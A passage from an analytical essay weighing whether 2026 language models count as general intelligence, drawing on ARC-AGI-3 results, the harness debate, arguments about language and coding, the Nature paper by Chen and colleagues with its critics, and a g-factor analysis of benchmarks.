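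The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach similarly points out that people learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has processed tens of thousands of times as much text. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because it leaves out what they see and touch and whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. What evolution built in would count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula, but nobody knows how much of it there is.

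*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The formula gives odd results for experts. A doctor who recognises a rare disease after thirty years of practice gets little credit for it, because the formula divides by experience, yet her patients would probably prefer her to a quick learner on the first day of training.

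### A test made of unfamiliar games

Chollet's formula is as hard to calculate as Legg and Hutter's, so he also built a test. In the original ARC benchmark, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Language models did poorly on it for five years. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) then questioned whether the benchmark was a suitable measure of intelligence. ARC Prize now believes that newer models were trained on many puzzles of this kind. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the code.

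ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the aim of the game. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on things that nearly everyone understands early in life, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that chase you. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

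To set a human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco to play 414 candidate games. It paid each person at least $115 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every game solved. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

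A model's score for a level is the baseline divided by the model's number of actions, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

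When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two people in ten solved each one. *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast with the models' scores "basically p-hacking" (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result), on the grounds that the rules guarantee high scores for people and penalize anything slightly below them. This is harsh, since the foundation published the scoring rule in full, but it is a good reason not to read a score of 0.5% as a two-hundredth of an ordinary person's ability, because many ordinary people would also have failed to finish.

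### From under 1% to nearly 100%

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
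| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

In the spring, the models' trouble was clearly with learning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, but it carried the mistake into the second level and never recovered. GPT-5.5 mistook another game, which was about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout. Both models could often see what an action had changed but failed to work out the rule behind it.

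By September that had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in OpenAI's harness, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but acknowledges that they did not. The result is a little stronger than it sounds, because the baseline is the median of the people who succeeded and leaves out everyone who gave up.

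This is much better evidence of general intelligence than any coding score, and it is hard to explain if language models only repeat what they have practised. However, developers could have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, as ARC Prize believes happened with its earlier puzzles, although it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. Counting actions also measures only what a model learns during the game. Astra had already been trained extensively, so its efficiency in the games doesn't address Bach's point about data.

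The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition accounts for the experience a system needs but not the computing it uses, and an employer would have to pay for both.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists several more models near the maximum score by late November. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 must come from OpenAI's harness, so the newer scores probably come from their developers' harnesses too. Smaller models score far lower on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles and 81.7% on their harder successors, but only 2.55% on the games. Each of these benchmarks was meant to measure the ability to handle novelty, yet a model could almost master one and still fail another. A model that masters the games may also fail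 a later test.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof. Its main reason is that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The Next Web quotes Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 grid games cover very little of that, so it has grounds to want more tests. Critics may suspect that it will always find another test, and they have a stronger case against its future benchmarks, which may test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Few people could pass a test of either, so a system might fail and still learn as well as a human.

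*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a broader reason for caution. It argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. The argument also counts against sceptics, because it implies that a system can make an obvious blunder and still have outstanding general intelligence.

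### Model, harness or team

Astra's two scores differ because of what happens to its reasoning between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. With that help, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness it reached only 62.7% at maximum effort. (The 66% that Forlini reported matches a figure that Chollet posted; 62.7% is the one in the foundation's published results.)

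The foundation at first kept harnesses off its official leaderboard, and it had good evidence for doing so. With a harness built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's builders had evidently put some of their own understanding of particular games into it. In the extreme case, a harness that replays human solutions gets a perfect score on the public games without any intelligence.

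OpenAI then objected that the official set-up was unfair to its models. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning preserved and its history condensed, and reported a score of 38.3% instead of the official 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are unacceptable, but general settings that any customer can use are fair if the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

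This seems the right place to draw the line. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and a person who had to rely on written notes would play worse too. So 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The Next Web points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because both come from the standard harness. Much of the launch coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%.

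Tools make it harder to compare models with people. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

A system may also contain several agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, an entry in which six agents with fixed roles share files and a working model of the game. It scored 38.1% on the public games at a cost of $18,000. In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, Bullard (2025) argues that the most advanced abilities may come from groups of agents with different skills, in which case looking for AGI in any one model would be a mistake.

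Whether to assess the model, the model with its tools or the whole team depends on the purpose. An employer who buys finished work can reasonably judge the team. Someone who wants to know whether the AI is intelligent has to ask who did the learning, and if engineers chose six roles after studying the games, they did some of it. One check is to move the whole arrangement, unchanged, to a task its builders did not foresee. Duke's harness failed that check on its second game. There is a stronger case for counting OpenAI's general settings as part of the system, because any developer can use them for other work.

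### General relative to what?

Every definition in this section needs a set of tasks. Legg and Hutter use all computable environments, and Chollet leaves the scope open. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that no system is general in itself. In his view, a claim of generality has to specify which tasks are included, how often each one comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use.

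The proof starts with any system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system meets the standard if the test consists only of the first task, but not if it consists only of the second. Its generality must therefore depend partly on the mix of tasks. Majumdar's own definition of AGI adds requirements such as learning quickly and transferring skills between tasks, but these too depend on the mix.

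Majumdar also argues that claims of generality are fragile, because a change in the mix of tasks can make a system fall below the standard. Suppose the standard requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system fails at only one rare kind. If that kind grows to 6% of the mix, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can disqualify a system, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% in this example. A system that succeeds on well over 95% of tasks can still qualify after a small change.

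Generality can be meaningful even though it depends on the tasks, just as a car's reliability rating is informative if buyers know which roads the testers used. Majumdar's requirement is useful because it turns "Astra is AGI" into a claim that evidence could support or refute. For example, ARC Prize's results show that Astra learns efficiently across small games with fixed rules when its reasoning is preserved and it has a few hundred dollars of computing per game.

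LeCun takes the objection further and says there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his public dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. LeCun argued that people only seem general to themselves. He said "we suck" at chess, for example, because human memory is too small to search through many possible moves. Hassabis called this "just plain incorrect" and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning equal competence at everything. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said the brain is general in principle because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He thought the same was true of large AI models. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess.

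LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

The reply defeats Hassabis's argument about what is possible in principle, because an old laptop could also compute anything with unlimited time and memory, and nobody calls it a general intelligence. But LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow, because most possible problems have no pattern to find and no use to anyone, so failing at them is hardly a limitation. People can learn to solve an enormous variety of the problems they care about, and most definitions of AGI refer to that kind of generality.

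The paper also argues that a truly general definition such as Legg and Hutter's is unachievable. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged evenly over all possible problems, because for every problem in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks. Legg and Hutter, however, give more weight to simple environments, where patterns tend to continue, so some systems do score higher than others. The theorem shows that the choice of weights matters, which is also Majumdar's point.

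LeCun and his colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that they do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores would then count for more than skill at coding, which would count for little in itself. But somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important, which is about as hard as deciding which work is "economically valuable".

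## Arguments that coding and language amount to general intelligence

LeCun's proposal gives little weight to coding and language skills in themselves. Other researchers think these skills deserve more weight than most other skills, because a system that has one of them can use it to do almost everything else. Philosophers have debated a simpler argument more, which is that today's models are intelligent because we would call a person intelligent if they behaved the same way.

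### Language as a gateway

In 2015, Blaise Agüera y Arcas's team at Google was working on the software that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. He agreed in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab that essentially nobody working on the problem, himself included, believed it would lead to general intelligence. His book *What Is Intelligence?*, which Antikythera publishes online, explains why. Engineers regarded text prediction as "AI complete", meaning that nobody could do it properly without solving general intelligence along the way, so they assumed that their predictors would stay mediocre. Then the predictors became very good. Agüera y Arcas kept the engineers' premise and drew the opposite conclusion, which he and Norvig defended in 2023 and he repeated to Musser in September 2026. In steps, the argument runs:

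1. Predicting text well requires knowledge of what the text is about, and sometimes reasoning about it.
2. Language models predict text well.
3. So language models have much of that knowledge and can do some of that reasoning.
4. People can put almost any mental task into words.
5. So a language model can take on almost any mental task, including tasks that nobody trained it for.

Premise 1 is clearly true of some sentences. To continue "the ball therefore hits the ground after", a network needs the result of a calculation, and there is no limit to how hard such sentences can be. In a filmed talk for Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas says that next-word prediction has "unbounded hardness".

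But text prediction rewards this kind of success very little. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a calculation, and that a network learns to give the right token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The penalty on that token falls from about 2.3 to 0.1, but the average penalty over all tokens falls by only about 0.002. A model can therefore predict text very well on average and still reason badly. Much of the reasoning in current models probably comes from the reinforcement learning that developers add after training on text prediction, which the argument leaves out. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that a model is likely to have more knowledge and reasoning the better it predicts, though no level of prediction counts as mastery.

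The evidence for step 5 is better. Agüera y Arcas changed his mind in 2021 while chatting with LaMDA, an early Google language model. He calls it "really dumb" by today's standards, but it could write a short working function that wasn't in its training data, explain why a joke was funny and apply a term he had just defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say the models of 2023 were general in five ways: topics, tasks, languages, types of input such as images and sound, and "instructability". They find the last especially significant because a user can invent a task, such as finding "equiantonyms" (pairs of opposites with the same number of letters), and the model can attempt it from the description alone, which no chess engine can do. The essay compares these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was feeble by modern standards but already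 general-purpose.

Their claim covers only information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. That leaves out a good deal of office work, such as writing a letter to a grieving client. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accuses the pair of shifting the goalposts, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving*, accuse the sceptics of the same thing.

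The best-known objection comes from neurology. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, add evidence from brain scans of healthy adults that the regions that process language do not support other kinds of thinking. They distinguish formal competence, or getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, or using language to achieve something, which draws on knowledge and reasoning. If models resemble people in this respect, fluent prose is evidence of formal competence only.

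Agüera y Arcas replies that models, unlike people, have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. A better reply is that the patients, such as a chess player who can't speak, show only that a person can reason without language. The objection requires evidence of the reverse, that someone can predict what a physicist or a lawyer will write next without any grasp of physics or law. The distinction drawn by Mahowald and colleagues even supports the gateway argument, since the training penalty depends on the content of the next word as well as its grammar.

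*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) questions whether the objection holds even for people. Two abilities that rely on different parts of an adult brain may still have developed together, with language shaping thought during childhood. However, a lack of separation in models may not be a strength. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) considers a suggestion that models would reason better if formal and functional competence were as distinct in them as in the brain.

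Text also can't teach what nobody writes down. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on his blog Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives the example of judges. Their written opinions cite statutes and precedents, but he thinks some decisions rest on policy or politics, which the opinions leave out. He reports that language models consequently decide cases more like law students than like judges, and that more training on words won't help. His conclusion about training is too strong, because legal scholars have been writing about judges' unstated reasons for a century, and presumably that writing is in the training data too. The text can't show which unstated reason moved a judge in a particular case, but most human lawyers don't know that either.

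Agüera y Arcas himself accepts that models still have limits. He told the Poggio Lab that taking in more text at a time has not given them long-term memory, and that they may even get worse as the text accumulates, because they don't forget instructions the user has since withdrawn. So "open-ended" describes the range of tasks a model can attempt much more than how many it will complete.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also appeal to a mathematical theorem that a neural network can in theory learn, from example inputs and outputs, to approximate any function that a computer can compute. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) counters that general intelligence is impossible for machines, because engineers would have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately describe. Neither argument establishes much about actual language models. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training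 on any particular collection of text will find the right network, and a machine can match people at a task without modelling how they do it, as Deep Blue did at chess.

### Programming as a general instrument

A missing ability matters less if a model can make up for it. Musser notes that models can already call on other software to cover their weak spots, and a model that writes code can produce that software itself. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, thinks this is why "next-word completion" misdescribes current systems. What they produce depends partly on what happens when their code runs, which is something outside the text. Nobody has an official version of the argument, but it goes roughly as follows:

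1. People do most office work through a computer.
2. A program can carry out any procedure that somebody can state exactly.
3. So a system that writes programs well can build a tool for any such procedure that it can't carry out directly.
4. Language models write programs well.
5. So language models can do most office work, or build what they need in order to do it.

Deep Blue couldn't have written a draughts program, whereas a language model that plays draughts badly can write one that plays it well.

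The most vivid example comes from ARC Prize, which let GPT-6 Astra play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in PRO-LONG, a harness where the model could run its own code in a sealed-off environment. Astra wrote new tools for each game, including programs to read the board, represent the state of play, search for good moves and plan ahead. For harder games it wrote small software libraries. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a program to find a way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen.

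That last program is the most impressive, because it protects against a mistake in Astra's own understanding of the game. Opus 4.7 had failed in the spring because it carried a wrong theory from one level to the next. Nobody had told Astra that the maze contained guards, so it also had to discover which tools it needed.

It is less clear that the tools gave Astra an ability it lacked. It had already scored 99.9% on the private games without being able to run code, when its reasoning was preserved between moves. The games also suit programs unusually well because their rules are fixed, so a solver that works once will work again.

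Sequoia Capital's *2026* makes the boldest claim about coding agents, calling them the first example of AGI. It uses a "functional" definition of AGI, "the ability to figure things out", which it says takes knowledge, reasoning and repeated attempts. It argues that coding agents had just added the ability to make repeated attempts. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and the essay says it was written by investors. It also urges founders to build and sell agents, so the firm has a financial interest in readers accepting the claim.

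The essay's main example is a recruiting task. A founder asks an agent to find someone who can win over software engineers and enjoys posting on social media. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have a real following, and which of those have been posting less, in case they are losing interest in their jobs. Of the three people left, one has just changed jobs and another runs a company that has just raised money. The agent drafts an email to the third, finishing the task in 31 minutes.

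The story describes well how a recruiter might work, but it ends before anyone finds out whether the agent was right. The woman may have been posting less because she had a new baby. The essay concedes that agents invent facts, lose track and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. It estimates that agents at the time could work reliably for about 30 minutes, whereas it says generally intelligent people work unsupervised for hours.

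The first difficulty is that premise 2 covers only procedures that somebody can state exactly. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, with little success, and eventually turned to programs that learn from labelled photographs, which worked. A model that codes can do the same, so it may be able to handle a task with no known rules if it has enough examples with correct answers. Letters to grieving clients are plentiful, but nobody has marked them right or wrong. The model could write the letter directly, but the result would then depend on its judgement, which its skill at code does not improve. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He sees no such standard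 for consoling a lonely person or writing a study of police brutality.

The argument does not cover physical work. Code helps a little, because an agent can order parts or book a plumber, and a program can steer a robot if one is available, but tasks such as lifting a patient can't be done with software alone.

In offices, the more serious difficulty is working out what to build. If a manager asks why customers are leaving, a model can quickly write a program that sorts customer complaints by topic and plots them by month. But if the customers who left never complained, the program will run correctly without explaining why they left. Astra had to work out the aim of each game it played, which is some evidence of this skill, but each game had one definite aim and showed the effect of every move. A model also won't write a tool to make up for a weakness it hasn't detected.

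A related defence of today's models is that they already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need the right software around them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, AGI doesn't yet exist. His second point is right when engineers have to build the software, but when the model builds what it needs during a task, as Astra did, the ability to build it is part of what the system can already do.

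### Judging models as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, avoid claiming that any one skill is special. The four, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, published their case in *Nature* in February. It comes down to this:

1. We conclude that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
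2. We should judge machines by the same evidence.
3. Language models now perform across as many fields as an individual person, and as well.
4. So if individual people have general intelligence, language models have it too.

They define general intelligence as strong performance in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They set no exact threshold, but they think we can classify new cases by comparing them with people, who clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which clearly lack it.

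Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. At the top are revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. (The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September is a candidate for the third.)

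As evidence from conversation, proponents cite a Turing test from March 2025. According to a passage reproduced in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test on which real people do worse than a machine is evidently measuring something other than intelligence, perhaps how closely a participant fits the judge's idea of a person.

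The evidence from expert-level work is stronger. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes a list of achievements that includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved with leading mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Chen and colleagues point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence. However, these results come from several systems. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but an enhanced version of Google's Gemini was among the systems that reached the gold-medal standard. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excelling at one type of task can't establish broad ability, so it matters whether one model can do all of these things. This objection has weakened since February, because a single model such as Astra can do most of them.

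Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections:

| Objection: language models… | Answer |
|---|---|
| only repeat patterns, like parrots | They solve new problems, and critics keep moving the predicted point of failure |
| lack a model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different |
| understand only words | Language holds compressed knowledge of the world, and models use it to help design experiments |
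| have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech |
| have no goals of their own | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent |
| have no sense of self | People have one, but intelligence doesn't require it |
| need too much data to learn | A chess master who took ten years plays as well as one who took one |
| make things up | People have false memories and biases too |
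| bring too little economic benefit | Profit may result from intelligence but doesn't define it |
| have an alien kind of intelligence | The human brain is only one possible design |

The reply to the objection that language models lack bodies is among the most persuasive. If an alien contacted us by radio and discussed physics, nobody would require it to have a body before calling it intelligent. But Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who replied in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, found an inconsistency in this argument. Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so they can't fairly dismiss the demand for one as bias towards humans when their own standard is human. They could fix this by leaving movement out of the definition,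 as Morris and colleagues do.

Will Conner objected in the same discussion that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when circumstances change. A contributor to Leiter Reports argues similarly that a system which waits for instructions is only a versatile tool, and that the intelligence belongs to whoever chooses the task. This seems too strict, since a consultant who works only on problems that clients bring is no less intelligent for it. She does have to set smaller goals along the way, but another contributor points out that models now do this too, dropping one approach and returning to an earlier one. The same contributor thinks models lack larger goals probably because companies don't want unpredictable products.

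The chess master comparison is clever but less convincing. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up a new game, most people would bet on the one who had needed only a year to learn chess. On Chollet's definition, that difference in how quickly they learn is a difference in intelligence. So the comparison works only for someone who already measures intelligence by performance.

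People make mistakes too, so invented facts don't rule out intelligence by themselves. But a commenter on Daily Nous thinks a model's errors are unpredictable, whereas a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong. If he is right, the unpredictability is a bigger problem than the number of errors, because an employer can plan only around weaknesses that someone knows about.

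### Whether people and models are comparable

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and people. Chen and colleagues treat the human mind and the language model as black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the mind is a black box. Scientists don't fully understand how it produces behaviour, and nobody has an explanation other than intelligence. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In his view, that principle already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence. He argues that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

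Vannacci is right that we know more about where a model came from. But "token prediction" describes how training shaped the network, not how the network solves a particular problem. Similarly, natural selection explains why people have brains but not how Euler found a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's condition is also impossible to meet, because any physical system's behaviour follows from its mechanism. By his test, neuroscientists who explained the brain would have shown that people aren't intelligent.

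Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, posted a more careful version of this argument on both blogs. He says we infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence is the best explanation for it, and a good explanation has to account for everything we know. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should be less confident after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing fake fruit. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce human-sounding text should make us less impressed when it does. Salvaggio goes further and calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it.

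This is a sound reason to discount the Turing test, since models learn from an enormous amount of human conversation. It is a much weaker reason to discount a correct proof or a working program. Imitating the style of a proof doesn't produce a valid one, and Salvaggio himself accepts that there is little difference between seeming to code and coding.

Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment in which a look-up table large enough to store an answer to every possible question passes any typed test without being intelligent. He concludes that behaviour alone can never prove intelligence. This is logically correct, but stored answers can't explain what language models do. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a model that answers new questions has to work the answers out somehow. Maudlin replies that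 size is beside the point, and that language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be quite small. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he was supposed to show.

Marcus and two colleagues also replied in *Nature*, and later published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this doesn't mean that they could reason flexibly about anything else. They also cite a more recent study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence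 or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

The news study is evidence of a weakness, and it fits the complaint about the philosophy professor. But the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour, looking at confidence as well as ratings, which is a reason to improve tests rather than stop relying on them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued more generally in 2023 that if a system passes a test and critics still deny that it is intelligent because of how it works, the critics should say what the test missed and amend it.

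The reply's argument about mathematics has also dated badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues play down the results of early 2026 as quick recombination of known techniques, on problems that may have stayed open partly because few people had tried them. That last explanation doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, which is a well-known problem.

Several contributors to Leiter Reports make a related claim, that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have already seen. Another contributor answers that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation breaks down when data have many dimensions, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, each described by 1,000 unrelated measurements. A new example has only about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the training range on any given measurement, but about an 86% chance of doing so on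 at least one. By that standard, models extrapolate on most new examples. Critics who say "only interpolation" usually mean something less mathematical, such as that no model would have written "Eleanor Rigby" before the Beatles did, which may be true but is also true of most people.

The conclusion in *Nature* also depends on the assumption that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody does. Melanie Mitchell, who thinks that humans have only a set of specific abilities, could accept every premise and still deny that there is any AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of different abilities, so the answer can be both yes and no. The *Nature* argument succeeds against critics who demand more of a machine than of a person. It doesn't show that a model can do any particular job,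 because employers rely on people having many ordinary abilities that no exam checks.

### What the word plays down

Todd doesn't think we have AGI yet. In spring 2026, he listed things that models still did worse than almost all humans. They couldn't manage a project lasting more than a few days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, they lost money running a vending machine when someone tried to scam them, and they were worse than children at Pokémon. They also learned little from long experience, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Some of this is out of date, since Astra operates ordinary software through the screen and learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Getting the bathroom decorated is a harder test, because it depends on a contractor who may be unreliable.

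Todd also has an objection that doesn't depend on the list. He calls the claim that AGI has arrived "rhetorically deflationary". People expect AGI to be an enormous event. If they hear that it is already here, and their lives look much the same, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Todd thinks an AI able to do almost everything a person can do would be more like an enormous addition to the workforce than a new tool, and could dramatically speed up economic growth and science. He wants people to be warned about that before it happens.

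This argument is about the effects of the term "AGI", so it can't show that Chen and colleagues are wrong about what models can do. They expect the term to have the opposite effect, and describe recognising current models as AGI as a wake-up call. Neither side offers evidence about how the public would react. Todd suggests naming the specific ability wherever possible, such as automating coding, AI research or most remote work at or below the cost of a skilled person. He wrote that none of these had happened yet, and people can check whether each one has without agreeing on what intelligence is.

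## Whether skill at code predicts or produces other skills

There are two reasons to expect a model that is excellent at code to be good at other things. Skill at code may correlate with skill at other tasks, or training on code may itself improve other abilities, which is called transfer. Correlation can exist without transfer. For example, schools with good football teams may also have good orchestras because rich schools can pay for both, even though football practice doesn't improve musical skill. Similarly, a developer with plenty of money and chips can improve a model's coding, law and chemistry separately.

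### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single ability, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained the pattern. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and in other species, including dogs and orangutans. They still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity, such as mental speed, or only a convenient summary of many overlapping abilities.

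Principal component analysis is a common way to measure the pattern. The analyst rescales the tests so that their scores have the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among the people or models. This sum is the first principal component. If it captures nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to predict its score on every test, and there is a strong general factor.

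The calculation is simple when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. If there are K tests and each has a variance of 1, the total variance is K. The first component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, so its share of the total is

[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.875, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5, or 90%, of the variance in scores. It would explain 20% even if the five tests were unrelated, so the share has to be judged against the number of tests. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the first component usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance.

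In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to language models. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis therefore used only the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and programming had about the same weight in it as the other subjects.

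Some of this arises because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Any two benchmarks will therefore correlate over several years, much as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's upward trend, the share fell to 77%. That is still a strong general factor, so a model that codes unusually well for its release date is usually better than its contemporaries at the other subjects too.

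He also divided the models by period, using four of the five tests (he left out science):

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
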